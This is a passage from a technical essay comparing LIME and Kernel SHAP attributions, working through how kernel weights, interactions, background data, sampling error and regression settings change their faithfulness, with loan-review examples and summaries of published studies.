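LIME's kernel for tables follows the third rule, because each changed column multiplies a row's weight by the same factor. For ten columns and the default width, $p$ equals $q = 0.267$, the probability that described LIME's weighted sample. The extra square root in the kernel that *lime tabular* defines has a small effect here, since $p$ would be 0.285 without it. The rule does not apply to text, for which LIME uses cosine distance by default.

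The table gives each feature's share of a term under four weightings. In the last column, each missing feature halves a coalition's weight, which corresponds to $p = 2/3$.

| Features in the term | Shapley kernel | Equal weights | Default LIME, ten columns | Weight halved per missing feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
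| 4 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.20 |

Only the Shapley kernel gives shares that add up to the whole interaction term at every order. For a fourth-order term, the four features' shares add up to 100% of the term under the Shapley kernel, 50% under equal weights and about 8% under default LIME. The default LIME figure is so low because few rows in its sample have all four features in the same bins as the instance.

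Two of the columns are related because the average of $p^{t-1}$ over all $p$ between 0 and 1 is $1/t$. Marichal and Mathonet use this to interpret the Shapley value as the average of the weighted coefficients when all players share one unknown probability of joining. If each player has a separate unknown probability, the average is the Banzhaf value.

A Shapley attribution mixes different effects of a feature by averaging its coefficient over $p$. With $p$ near 0, almost every feature is missing, and a feature's coefficient is its effect when added alone to the background. With $p$ near 1, almost every feature is present, and the coefficient is the change in output when the feature is removed from the instance. For debt in the loan example, the coefficient is 0.05 at one extreme and 0.20 at the other, and the Shapley value is 0.125. LIME users can move along this range by changing the width,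 while Kernel SHAP averages over all of it.

In general, no single neighbourhood of this kind reproduces the Shapley coefficients when a black box has interactions of several orders. Matching them requires $p = 0.50$ for pairs, 0.58 for three-way terms and 0.63 for four-way terms.

Marichal and Mathonet's formula also allows each feature to have its own probability, which matters for categorical columns. A feature's share of an interaction then depends on the product of the *other* features' probabilities. Suppose 90% of the bank's applicants are salaried, so that a row in LIME's weighted sample keeps this applicant's employment type with probability 0.91. If low income and salaried employment have an interaction of 0.15, LIME gives 0.136 to income and 0.040 to employment, whereas the Shapley kernel gives 0.075 to each. LIME gives income more because changing her income makes a difference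 in most sampled rows, which are salaried, while changing her employment type makes a difference only in the roughly one quarter of rows that share her income bin.

### A three-way interaction

Suppose the bank also has a model that refers applications for manual review. It outputs 1 if an applicant has high debt, low income and a recent missed payment, and 0 otherwise. The applicant has all three traits and the reference applicant has none, so $v = z_1 z_2 z_3$.

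Kernel SHAP gives each trait a coefficient of 1/3 and has an intercept of 0. The equal-weight fit has coefficients of 1/4 and an intercept of −1/4. The table compares their outputs with the black box's, and also includes Kernel SHAP's surrogate with the same coefficients but the best intercept for them, −3/8.

| Traits present | Coalitions | Black box | Kernel SHAP | Equal-weight fit | Kernel SHAP with a free intercept |
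|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.38 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Total squared error | | | 1.67 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The equal-weight fit has the smallest squared error of any linear function over equally weighted coalitions, by definition. Kernel SHAP's error is more than three times as large, and it exceeds even the 0.875 from predicting the average output, 1/8, for every coalition. Freeing the intercept removes 96% of Kernel SHAP's excess error over the equal-weight fit. The Shapley coefficients are therefore nearly as good as the best ones, and most of the excess arises because the endpoint constraints fix the intercept.

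The reason is that the constraints determine the surrogate's average output. For any coalition and its complement, the surrogate's two outputs add up to $v(\varnothing) + v(N)$. Its average over all coalitions is therefore the midpoint between the endpoints, whatever the black box does in between. Here the midpoint is 0.5 and the black box's average is 0.125. Under equal weights, Kernel SHAP's mean squared error has three parts:

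$$\text{error}_{\text{SHAP}} = \text{error}_{\text{best}} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_i (\phi_i - B_i)^2 + \left(\frac{v(\varnothing)+v(N)}{2} - \bar v\right)^2$$

Here $B_i$ is the Banzhaf value of feature $i$, and $\bar v$ is the black box's average output over all coalitions. In the review model, the error of the best linear fit contributes 0.063, the difference in coefficients 0.005 and the misplaced average 0.141.

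With only the three relevant features, changing the weights could not reduce the error while keeping the constraints. The traits are interchangeable and their coefficients must add up to 1, so any kernel based on coalition size gives 1/3 to each. With ten columns, seven of them irrelevant, different weights can reduce the error slightly. *Alternative Methods to SHAP Derived from Properties of Kernels* (Hiraki, Ishihara and Shino, 2024) solves the constrained regression for any kernel that depends only on coalition size. With equal weights, each feature gets its Banzhaf value plus an equal share of whatever the Banzhaf values leave unallocated, so the three traits get 0.275 each and the seven irrelevant columns get 0.025 each.

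This fit has a mean squared error of 0.205, against 0.208 for Kernel SHAP. The improvement is tiny, and to achieve it the fit credits seven columns that the model ignores. The Shapley kernel is therefore a sensible choice for this model once the endpoint constraints are in place. Someone who wants the surrogate to predict the model's outputs for other coalitions has more reason to object to the constraints than to the finite weights.

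The direction of the error is also predictable. If all the interaction terms are positive, the output of Kernel SHAP's surrogate never falls below that of the black box. A partly complete interaction adds nothing to the black box's output, but the surrogate adds a share of the interaction term for each feature present. An applicant with two of the three traits gets 0.67 from the surrogate and 0 from the black box. If all the interaction terms are negative, as in the sickness score, the surrogate's output never rises above the black box's. It gives a patient with only a fever a score of 1, when the actual score is 5.

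The loss of faithfulness grows with the number of features in the interaction. Kernel SHAP's mean squared error over equally weighted coalitions is twice that of the best linear fit for a pair, about 11 times for a five-way term, and about 280 times for a ten-way term. A ten-way term is zero in all but one of its 1,024 coalitions, so the best linear fit stays close to zero, while Kernel SHAP's surrogate must rise from 0 to 1 in equal steps as features are added. Decision trees can produce such terms because a leaf applies only to rows that pass every test on the path to it. These ratios are for a single isolated interaction, and the relative loss would be much smaller in a model whose output comes mostly from single-feature effects.

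### The same model in narrower neighbourhoods

Equal weights are hardly a local standard because they count distant coalitions as much as nearby ones, so the next table scores both surrogates over neighbourhoods with different values of $p$. The local fit is the linear regression fitted with each neighbourhood's own weights. R² is negative when a surrogate does worse than always predicting the neighbourhood's average.

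| Neighbourhood | Local fit: each coefficient | Local fit: output for the applicant | Local fit: R² | Kernel SHAP: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.267$ (default LIME) | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.16 | −5.29 |
| $p = 0.5$ (equal weights) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 | −0.90 |
| $p = 2/3$ | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.63 | −0.07 |
| $p = 0.9$ | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The local fit necessarily has the higher R² in every row. As the neighbourhood contracts around the applicant, Kernel SHAP's R² rises but levels off at about 0.56, while the local fit's approaches 1. This is because nearly all the altered copies very close to her lack just one trait, and the black box outputs 0 for these copies while Kernel SHAP's surrogate outputs 0.67.

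At the applicant herself, however, Kernel SHAP is the most accurate of the three. It outputs exactly 1, as the model does, while the local fit at $p = 2/3$ outputs 0.74 and default LIME outputs 0.18. Default LIME's coefficients of 0.07 also suggest that none of the three traits matters much. It beats Kernel SHAP over its own neighbourhood mainly because the black box outputs 0 almost everywhere there. A loan officer who wants to know why the model flagged this applicant learns more from three attributions of 0.33 than from three of 0.07.

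The advantage of a local fit therefore depends on the neighbourhood being local. Applying a distance kernel to a complete list of coalitions always makes $p$ greater than 1/2, since every missing feature lowers the weight. LIME's sampling lowers $p$, because a sampled row keeps each of the applicant's bins only a quarter of the time. Raising $p$ even to 1/2 in a ten-column table would require reducing the kernel width from 2.37 to about 0.67. The 5,000 sampled rows would then have a total weight of about 5, too little for a stable fit.

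### Why pairs are different

The Shapley kernel and equal weights both split a pairwise interaction in half. This holds for any kernel that gives a coalition and its complement the same weight. To see why, replace each $z$ with $u = 2z - 1$, which is $+1$ for a present feature and $-1$ for a missing one. Then

$$z_1 z_2 = -\frac14 + \frac12 z_1 + \frac12 z_2 + \frac14 u_1 u_2$$

Swapping present and missing features reverses the sign of every $u$ but leaves the product $u_1 u_2$ unchanged. Under a symmetric kernel, the product is therefore uncorrelated with each feature and cannot affect the coefficients. It can affect the intercept, because the kernel may give more weight to coalitions in which the two features agree than to those in which they differ. The Shapley kernel is an extreme case because it gives infinite weight to the endpoints, where both features agree.

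If a black box has no interactions among three or more features, Kernel SHAP's attributions are identical to the coefficients of an equal-weight regression. In the loan example, both regressions give 0.125 to debt and 0.125 to income, but the intercept is 0.0125 in the equal-weight regression and 0.05 in Kernel SHAP. The equal-weight surrogate is wrong by 0.0375 in every case: too low for people with both traits or neither, and too high for people with one. Kernel SHAP's surrogate is exact for people with both or neither and 0.075 too high for people with one. Its mean squared error is twice that of the equal-weight surrogate, and lowering its intercept by 0.0375 would remove the difference.

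This kind of loss doesn't matter to a loan officer who looks only at the attributions, because she doesn't need the intercept to rank features. It does matter if she uses the surrogate to predict the output for a similar applicant. The intercept differs from the best one by a quarter of the sum of all the pairwise interactions, so many small interactions of the same sign can add up to a large offset, while interactions of opposite signs partly cancel.

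A distance kernel has no such symmetry, so how it splits a two-feature interaction depends on the kernel's width. In the loan example, debt gets 0.09 from default LIME, 0.15 from a kernel that halves the weight for each missing feature, and 0.125 from Kernel SHAP.

### Reversed signs and rankings

Different shares can also reverse the sign of an attribution if a feature's own effect and its interactions have opposite signs. In the sickness score, fever's coefficient in a weighted fit is $5 - 8p$. This is positive when $p$ is below 0.625 and negative when $p$ is above it, so halving the weight for each missing symptom ($p = 2/3$) gave a negative attribution.

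For a patient with both symptoms, that negative sign was right and Kernel SHAP's positive sign was misleading. But default LIME can get the sign wrong where Kernel SHAP gets it right. For example, a feature might have an effect of 1 on its own and an interaction of −3 with one other feature. If an instance has both features, removing the first raises the output by 2. The Shapley kernel gives that feature −0.5, which has the right sign, but with ten columns default LIME gives it +0.2. Default LIME gives very little weight to what happens near the instance, less than Kernel SHAP does.

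The two decision trees in Lundberg and Lee's 2016 paper show that such changes also occur in trained models. LIME and the Shapley regression gave effects of different sizes in the sparse tree and opposite signs for some effects in the dense one. Both results are plausible given how each method divides interactions among features. A tree that uses three features can have interactions of order three at most. With 100 columns and default settings, LIME would give each feature about 6% of a three-way term, and the Shapley kernel would give it 33%. A tree that uses ten features can have terms of many orders and both signs, so a feature's total can be positive under one kernel and negative under another. But the experiment covers only one prediction from each tree, so it doesn't show how often reversals happen. Lundberg and Lee also estimated the Shapley values with a debiased lasso, a penalised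 regression corrected for the penalty's bias, so the kernel was not the only difference from LIME.

Rankings can change even when all the effects are positive. Suppose the bank adds a fourth trait to the review model, a recently opened account, which raises the score by 0.3 regardless of the others:

$$v = 0.3\,z_1 + z_2 z_3 z_4$$

The Shapley kernel gives the new account 0.30 and each of the three interacting traits 0.33, so the interacting traits rank higher. Equal weights give each interacting trait 0.25, so the new account ranks first. For an applicant with all four traits, removing the new account lowers the score by 0.3, and removing any one of the others lowers it by 1. By this measure, Kernel SHAP ranks the traits better than the equal-weight fit does, even though the equal-weight fit has a smaller squared error. A distance kernel gives the same order as Kernel SHAP when $p$ exceeds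 0.55.

Kernel SHAP's success in this example depends on how much the new account adds. If it added 0.4 instead of 0.3, it would also rank first under the Shapley kernel, although removing one of the interacting traits would still lower the output by 1. A local fit at $p = 2/3$ would still rank those traits first, with 0.44 each.

Removing two traits at a time also changes the outcome. In the original model, Kernel SHAP's two highest-ranked traits both belong to the interaction. Removing them lowers the score by 1, because the second removal has no further effect. The equal-weight fit ranks the new account first and an interacting trait second, and removing those two lowers the score by 1.3. A ranking of single features cannot show that once one interacting trait is removed, removing the other two has no further effect. A surrogate with a separate term for the interaction could show this.

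### What an average leaves out

Interactions make a feature's contribution vary between coalitions, and the Shapley value is only an average of those contributions. In the three-trait review model, high debt adds 1 to the coalition of the other two traits and 0 to each of the three smaller coalitions. Its Shapley value, 1/3, equals none of these contributions. A trait that added 1/3 to every coalition would get the same attribution.

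*Shapley Residuals* by Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), which *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (2024) cites, proposes a way to measure the information lost when a Shapley value averages a feature's contributions across coalitions. It treats the Shapley value as a projection, which keeps part of a feature's behaviour and discards the rest, and computes the discarded part for each feature. This residual is zero for a feature that adds the same amount to every coalition. A large residual means that the feature's effect depends heavily on which other features are present.

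A residual would help the loan officer distinguish the trait that always adds 1/3 from the trait that adds 1 or nothing, but it would not tell her which other traits are involved. It also measures variation over all coalitions, including those far from the applicant, so a large residual does not necessarily mean the attribution is misleading about similar applicants.

Other additive explanations share this problem. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) point out in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* that a function with interactions has no unique additive explanation. They cite Orlenko and Moore's study of simulated genetic data, in which different importance measures, including SHAP, found the genes with the largest individual effects but disagreed about the genes that acted through interactions.

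Tan and colleagues studied global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. They trained a neural network on 50,000 samples from a function with known interactions, then compared several additive explanations of the network. These included Shapley values averaged over many instances and a distilled explanation, which is an additive model trained to reproduce the network's outputs. The explanations had curves of broadly similar shape but allocated the interactions somewhat differently. The averaged Shapley values came closest to the total effect, which credits each feature with the average of every interaction it takes part in. Tan and colleagues write that "all allocations are valid" and that one cannot quantify which is better.

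One of their interactions, the product $x_1 x_2$ with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1, shows how much averaging over instances can hide. For any fixed value of $x_1$, the product averages zero, so the interaction does not appear in the global curves. It does appear in a local explanation. For an instance with both features equal to 1, the Shapley kernel gives each feature half of the product, +0.5. If $x_2$ is −1 instead, each gets −0.5, so the attribution for $x_1$ changes sign although $x_1$ has not changed.

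On several regression and classification tasks, Tan and colleagues found that distilled explanations were generally the most accurate additive explanations. They call this unsurprising, since distillation trains the explanation to match the black box. An unconstrained fit has a similar advantage over Kernel SHAP in the worked example, but Tan and colleagues' result is only indirect evidence about LIME. Their distilled models could fit a curve for each feature and covered the whole dataset, and their accuracy scores measured how well an explanation predicted the original labels.

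### Credit and prediction

Defenders of Kernel SHAP can reply that squared error over coalitions is the wrong test, because the Shapley value is a rule for sharing a payoff. For Faigle and Grabisch, a value should represent each player's contribution to the total "as faithfully as possible". This is also a kind of faithfulness, but to each player's share of one total. On this view, the outputs of smaller coalitions matter only as evidence of what each player contributed.

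The other weightings fail by that standard. The three traits in the review model jointly raise the score from 0 to 1, but their attributions sum to 0.75 with equal weights, 0.21 with default LIME, and 1.33 with a kernel with $p = 2/3$. With Kernel SHAP they sum to exactly 1, and equal shares are the natural division because the traits are interchangeable.

The sharing argument justifies the Shapley kernel, but it is less convincing as a defence of Kernel SHAP as a local surrogate, which is how Lundberg and Lee also present it. They write that inspecting the surrogate gives "an understanding of the original model's behavior near the prediction", and that their theory justifies a particular local kernel. LIME's designers intended a local kernel's weights to keep rising towards the instance, but the Shapley kernel's weights do not, as Hiraki and colleagues also observe.

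Marichal and Mathonet take the view that no single index suits every practical situation and that the choice depends on the problem. One of their examples, a majority vote among three players, shows why a loan applicant and an auditor might need different ones. Suppose the review model flagged anyone with at least two of the three traits, instead of requiring all three:

$$v = z_1 z_2 + z_2 z_3 + z_1 z_3 - 2 z_1 z_2 z_3$$

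For an applicant with all three traits, the Shapley kernel again gives each trait 1/3. An auditor dividing responsibility for the flag may accept the same answer for both models, since in both cases three interchangeable traits produced the same score. But the applicant wants to know whether paying off her debt would help. It would lower her score from 1 to 0 under the original model and change nothing under the majority model. Kernel SHAP gives debt 1/3 in both cases, whereas a local fit at $p = 0.9$ gives it 0.81 in the original model and 0.18 in the majority model.

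## Differences that do not come from the weights

The worked examples above gave both regressions the same value function and every coalition. Running the LIME and SHAP libraries on the same table changes much more than the weights. The libraries fill in missing features differently and draw different samples, and they may apply different penalties or explain different outputs. These differences could also cause a gap in faithfulness, and some of them favour Kernel SHAP. To attribute the gap to the Shapley kernel, an experimenter would have to fit both regressions to the same coalitions and outputs and change only the weights.

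### What replaces a missing feature

These other differences are easiest to see in a model without interactions, where the weights make no difference. Suppose salaried employment lowers the probability of default by 0.10, low income raises it by 0.05, and the two effects add up. Nine in ten applicants are salaried and a quarter have low income. For a salaried applicant with low income, LIME compares each trait with its absence, so employment gets −0.10 and income gets +0.05. Kernel SHAP compares the applicant with the background data. If that data is representative, most of its rows are salaried too, so employment gets only −0.01, while income gets +0.0375. LIME ranks employment first and Kernel SHAP ranks income first, although both describe the model correctly.

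The choice of background also changes Kernel SHAP's own attributions. In the original loan example, debt got 0.125 when the background was one applicant with neither trait. Suppose instead that the background represents all applicants, a quarter of whom have high debt and, independently, a quarter low income. Debt then gets 0.108. LIME gave it 0.09, so changing the background closes about half of the gap between the methods. If everyone in the background has high debt and normal income, debt gets 0 and income gets 0.20.

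Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) conclude in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that LIME and Shapley values explain different things. If a model predicts a driver's probability of crashing, Shapley values explain how that probability differs from the average over all drivers, while LIME explains how it differs from the average over similar drivers. The description of LIME is only roughly true, because its default sample is not local and its coefficients need not add up to any such difference.

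### Correlated features

Both methods query the black box on rows that could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. LIME's sampling ignores all correlations. Kernel SHAP combines part of the applicant's row with part of a real background row, so it preserves correlations within each part and breaks only those between the two. In the coalitions with the most weight, all but one column come from the same row. Kernel SHAP's rows are therefore likely to be more realistic, which helps it if the black box behaves oddly on impossible inputs.

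Aas and colleagues measured the error caused by the independence assumption. They kept the Shapley kernel but replaced the marginal value function with estimates of the conditional one, which fills in missing features only with plausible values. They simulated data for which they could compute the conditional Shapley values, and evaluated every coalition, so coalition sampling added no error. With three features and a linear model, standard Kernel SHAP did well when the features were independent, but every conditional estimate beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. With ten skewed features and a piecewise constant model, Kernel SHAP's mean absolute error was 1.182, compared with 0.199 for the best conditional estimate.

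They also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank transactions. The standard and conditional versions largely agreed on two features that were almost independent of the rest, and disagreed strongly on two others, at least one of which was correlated with many other features. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under the conditional version lowered it most under the standard one.

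These results are weaker evidence against Kernel SHAP's faithfulness than they seem, because Aas and colleagues measured error against conditional Shapley values. Suppose a model outputs an applicant's income, measured in standard deviations from the mean. One applicant's income and savings are both one standard deviation above average, and the two have a correlation of 0.8 across applicants. If the features are normally distributed, the conditional Shapley values are 0.6 for income and 0.4 for savings, although the model never uses savings. Standard Kernel SHAP gives 1 and 0, which describes the model correctly but counts as an error of 0.4 on each feature when compared with the conditional values. The conditional values are more useful to someone who wants to know what can be inferred from an applicant's savings.

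### A local background with the same weights

*Neighbourhood SHAP* makes Kernel SHAP more local without changing the Shapley kernel. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021), proposed giving more weight to background rows that resemble the instance. The value function becomes a weighted average:

$$v_\sigma(S) = \frac{\sum_i d_i\, f\bigl(x_S, b^{(i)}_{\bar S}\bigr)}{\sum_i d_i}, \qquad d_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D\bigl(x_{\bar S},\, b^{(i)}_{\bar S}\bigr)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

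Here $b^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th background row, and $D$ measures how far its values for the missing features are from the instance's. With a very large bandwidth $\sigma$, all rows have equal weight and the result is ordinary Kernel SHAP. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the replacement values approach the instance's own and all the attributions approach zero. The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output in the neighbourhood. Changing the bandwidth requires no new queries, because only the weights $d_i$ change.

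One of their simulations shows how much the background can matter. The model outputs $x_3$ if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is above 1, and 0 otherwise. All three features are spread evenly between −2 and 2, and the instance has 1.001 for each. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues report these attributions:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Share of $x_3$ in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.624 | 93% |
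| Kernel SHAP | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.819 | 82% |
| Neighbourhood SHAP, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0.063 | 0.074 | 0.079 | 37% |

Making the background local changed the explanation far more than switching from Kernel SHAP to LIME did. The local version makes sense for this instance, since a tiny decrease in both $x_1$ and $x_2$ would change the output to zero.

In another simulation, the model's output changed abruptly when a feature crossed zero. The attributions that LIME and Kernel SHAP gave that feature did not depend on how far the instance was from the boundary, so both methods described the model's global behaviour. With Neighbourhood SHAP, the attribution shrank with distance.

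Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also tested local fidelity on bike-rental, Boston housing and iris data, using boosted trees as the black box. They altered each instance by splicing in reference values, and gave more weight to errors on references close to the instance. In small neighbourhoods, explanations with narrow bandwidths predicted the model's outputs significantly better than those with wide ones. The advantage was larger in tables with fewer features, which they attribute to meaningful distances being harder to measure in many dimensions. The test shows that some of Kernel SHAP's local error comes from its background, and that this error can be reduced while keeping the Shapley weights. They did not include LIME, so the test does not show which method is more faithful.

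The choice of background can also reverse the sign of an attribution. For one hot day in the bike data, Kernel SHAP gave temperature a positive attribution and Neighbourhood SHAP with a narrow bandwidth gave it a negative one. The correlation between temperature and rentals is 0.47 across the whole dataset but −0.08 among days about as hot as this one. The second correlation is weak and describes the data rather than the model, so it only loosely supports the negative sign.

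A local background also makes the queries more realistic. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell real rows from spliced ones, and the classifiers did significantly worse when the replacement values came from nearby rows. They then built a deceptive model for data on criminal reoffending that used only race on rows that looked real and an unrelated column on rows that looked artificial. The unrelated column affected Kernel SHAP's explanations but not those of Neighbourhood SHAP. However, a narrow bandwidth makes explanations noisier when the instance lies in a sparse region, because few background rows then carry much weight.

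### Sampling error

When a table has too many features for the SHAP library to evaluate every coalition, Kernel SHAP estimates the Shapley values rather than computing them exactly. LIME's coefficients are estimates too. If either method uses too small a sample, it will look less faithful regardless of its weights.

Covert and Lee measured this error for a prediction on census income data by repeating the estimate 250 times. Nearly all of it was variance (scatter between runs) rather than bias. They also tried a provably unbiased version, which replaces the matrix $\hat A$ in the regression formula with its exact expected value. This version was so much noisier that, on four datasets, it needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy. Kernel SHAP's variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times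 as many. Covert and Lee suggest sampling until the largest standard deviation among the attributions is below, for example, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest attribution.

*Paired sampling*, which evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement, is an improvement that requires less computation. Covert and Lee found that it reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 2.5 to 14, with an average of about 9. The SHAP library already pairs its samples, but a comparison may use another implementation that does not.

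Pairing works for the same reason that the Shapley kernel splits a two-feature interaction equally. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* divides the value function into an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign. Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and pairing lets the regression fit that part separately. A product of two features coded as +1 and −1 is even, so it cannot distort the attributions in a paired sample. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) prove more generally in *PolySHAP* that, for any value function, paired Kernel SHAP gives exactly the same estimates as a regression that also has a term for every pair of features.

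However, each pair requires two queries. *Adalina* (2026) derives an exact condition for pairing to be worthwhile in a related family of estimators, and shows that pairing can make estimates worse when the condition fails. Roughly, removing the even part justifies the second query only if the even part is larger than the odd part.

Another improvement is to change which coalitions the algorithm draws. With 20 columns and no exhaustive enumeration of small sizes, Kernel SHAP would pick a size of 1 or 19 about 30% of the time. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, pick every size equally often, so these two sizes come up 11% of the time. A *leverage score* measures how much a single row can influence a regression, and they prove that in this regression it depends only on the coalition's size:

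$$\ell(S) = \binom{M}{|S|}^{-1}$$

Drawing coalitions in proportion to this score makes all sizes equally likely. The regression reweights the sampled rows to correct for this change, so it still estimates Shapley values. Musco and Witter prove that a number of evaluations roughly proportional to $M \log M$ is enough to bring the weighted squared error close to its minimum.

Leverage SHAP was tested on eight datasets with boosted trees, for which exact Shapley values could be computed. On the Adult census data, with ten evaluations per feature, the average squared error relative to the squared size of the attributions was 6.0% for plain Kernel SHAP, 1.0% for the SHAP library's version and 0.4% for Leverage SHAP. Across all the datasets, Leverage SHAP reduced the library's error by about half. Plain Kernel SHAP and the library's version use the same Shapley kernel, so the gap between them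 does not come from the weights, and a comparison with LIME can depend on which version is used.

Musco and Witter also found that the estimates get worse as the best linear fit gets worse. Interactions therefore make Kernel SHAP's estimates noisier, in addition to making the choice of weights matter. If Kernel SHAP scores poorly on a model with strong interactions, the cause may be sampling error rather than the kernel. Increasing the number of coalitions is a simple check, because it reduces sampling error without reducing the effect of the weights.

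It also helps to avoid drawing the same coalition twice. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes a way to do this, along with a bootstrap method for estimating the remaining uncertainty. Once the sample includes every coalition, the sampling error is zero. A small background still leaves some error, because each coalition's value is an average over the background rows.

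### Settings of the regression and the output

Ordinary settings can also create a gap in faithfulness. Both libraries keep ten features by default but choose them by different procedures, so when a table has many columns, the two explanations may cover different ones. LIME also uses a ridge penalty, which Kernel SHAP lacks. The penalty lowers LIME's local fidelity at narrow kernel widths and could make Kernel SHAP look better than it would based on its weights alone.

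If the user turns off LIME's binning, the two methods no longer measure the same quantity. LIME's coefficient for a numerical column is then a slope, the change in output per standard deviation of the feature. Kernel SHAP's attribution is a contribution. For a linear model with independent features, it equals

$$\phi_j = \beta_j\bigl(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j]\bigr)$$

where $\beta_j$ is the model's own coefficient. An applicant with exactly average income gets an attribution of zero for income from Kernel SHAP, however strongly the model depends on it, while LIME reports the full slope. A test that nudges each feature slightly would favour LIME here, and a test that replaces each feature with its average would favour Kernel SHAP.

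The scale of the output determines how large the interactions are. In the loan example, the interaction accounts for 0.15 of the 0.25 rise in probability, or 60%. Measured in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, the same interaction accounts for only 29% of the rise. A logistic regression has no interactions in log-odds but usually has them in probabilities. An experimenter who explains log-odds with Kernel SHAP and probabilities with LIME gives Kernel SHAP the easier task in both cases. Aas and colleagues note that sums of some of the attributions can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when the output is a probability. They consider the choice of scale more practical than mathematical, because log-odds avoid this problem but are harder to interpret.

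Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions mean something only relative to choices like these, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

### A comparison with a noise floor

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, controlled several of these settings. He trained a random forest on UCI Adult, a census dataset, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and then froze it. Before passing a person's age to the forest, he replaced it with the midpoint of a bin, using three, five or ten bins of either equal width or equal numbers of people. He measured how much this changed the attribution for age in 120 people. Kernel SHAP and LIME both explained probabilities and covered all 12 features, and he turned off LIME's own binning, which would have binned age even in the unchanged condition.

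Since both methods are random, Patel also ran each one repeatedly on unchanged inputs. The typical difference between two such runs is the *noise floor*. The table gives the typical change caused by binning as a multiple of each method's own floor:

| Bins for age | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 |
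| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 |

Binning changed Kernel SHAP's attribution by more than its noise floor in all six conditions, but changed LIME's by more than its floor in only two. Patel used the same random draws before and after binning, while the floor compares different draws. A ratio of change to noise floor below 1 therefore shows only that binning's effect on LIME was smaller than the variation between runs, not that there was no effect.

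LIME's higher noise floor explains only part of the contrast. When Patel expressed each attribution as a share of the total, Kernel SHAP's change was still 3 to 14 times LIME's. He offers three possible reasons but could not separate them. None depends on the finite weights of the Shapley kernel. First, Kernel SHAP's attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so a change in the prediction must change them, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb it. Second, Kernel SHAP treats the binned model exactly as if the person and the background had binned ages, while LIME fits a straight line through the steps that binning creates. Third, LIME's noise may hide a real effect.

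LIME's attributions for age also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as Kernel SHAP's between repeated runs. But as Patel points out, Kernel SHAP used more model queries. It evaluated 1,500 of the 4,096 possible coalitions with 40 background rows each, for a total of 60,000 queries, while LIME used 5,000. If LIME's scatter is inversely proportional to the square root of its sample size, 12 times as many queries would reduce it by a factor of about 3.5, enough to remove most or all of the gap. Kernel SHAP's noise may also be understated if every run used the same 40 background rows, since a different 40 would have given somewhat different attributions.

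Binning hardly changed the ranking of the features, and the top three were typically the same before and after for both methods. The sizes of the attributions did change, at least with Kernel SHAP, but a reader who only uses explanations to find the top features would not have noticed. The predictions barely changed, with at most 5.8% of people moving to the other class.

Turning on LIME's binning also raised the surrogate's median R², the measure of local fidelity, from 0.545 to 0.620. A study could report either number for the same forest and the same people. Changes in the attributions also did not show up in R², which stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in every condition with binning off, including the one in which LIME's attribution for age moved by more than three times its noise floor.

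Patel tested only one feature, one dataset and one type of model, and did not conclude that either method is preferable. He measured how much the explanations change, which does not show whether they are right, because a method that returned the same numbers for everyone would be perfectly stable.

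## What faithfulness tests measure and which method each favours

A faithfulness test compares an explanation with the model's behaviour, and researchers have proposed many such tests. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrote eight of them in a common form. The tests differ in which altered rows they send to the model, which responses they count in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the responses into one score. The choice of rows matters a great deal in a comparison of LIME and Kernel SHAP, because each method fits its surrogate to certain rows, and a test that queries similar rows gives that method an advantage.

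### Each surrogate wins under its own weights

Suppose that LIME and Kernel SHAP use the same coalitions and the same value function, with no ridge penalty and no feature selection. Let $g_w$ be the linear surrogate that least squares finds for the weights $w$. For every other linear surrogate $g$,

$$\sum_S w(S)\,\bigl(g_w(S) - v(S)\bigr)^2 \;\le\; \sum_S w(S)\,\bigl(g(S) - v(S)\bigr)^2$$

because least squares chooses $g_w$ to make the left-hand side as small as possible. Kernel SHAP's surrogate is one of the other linear surrogates, so it cannot have a lower error than LIME's under LIME's weights. At best it ties, as it does when the black box is a sum of single-feature effects. If Kernel SHAP does beat LIME on fresh rows from LIME's own neighbourhood, the cause must be something other than the weights, such as LIME's penalty, too small a sample or different replacement values.

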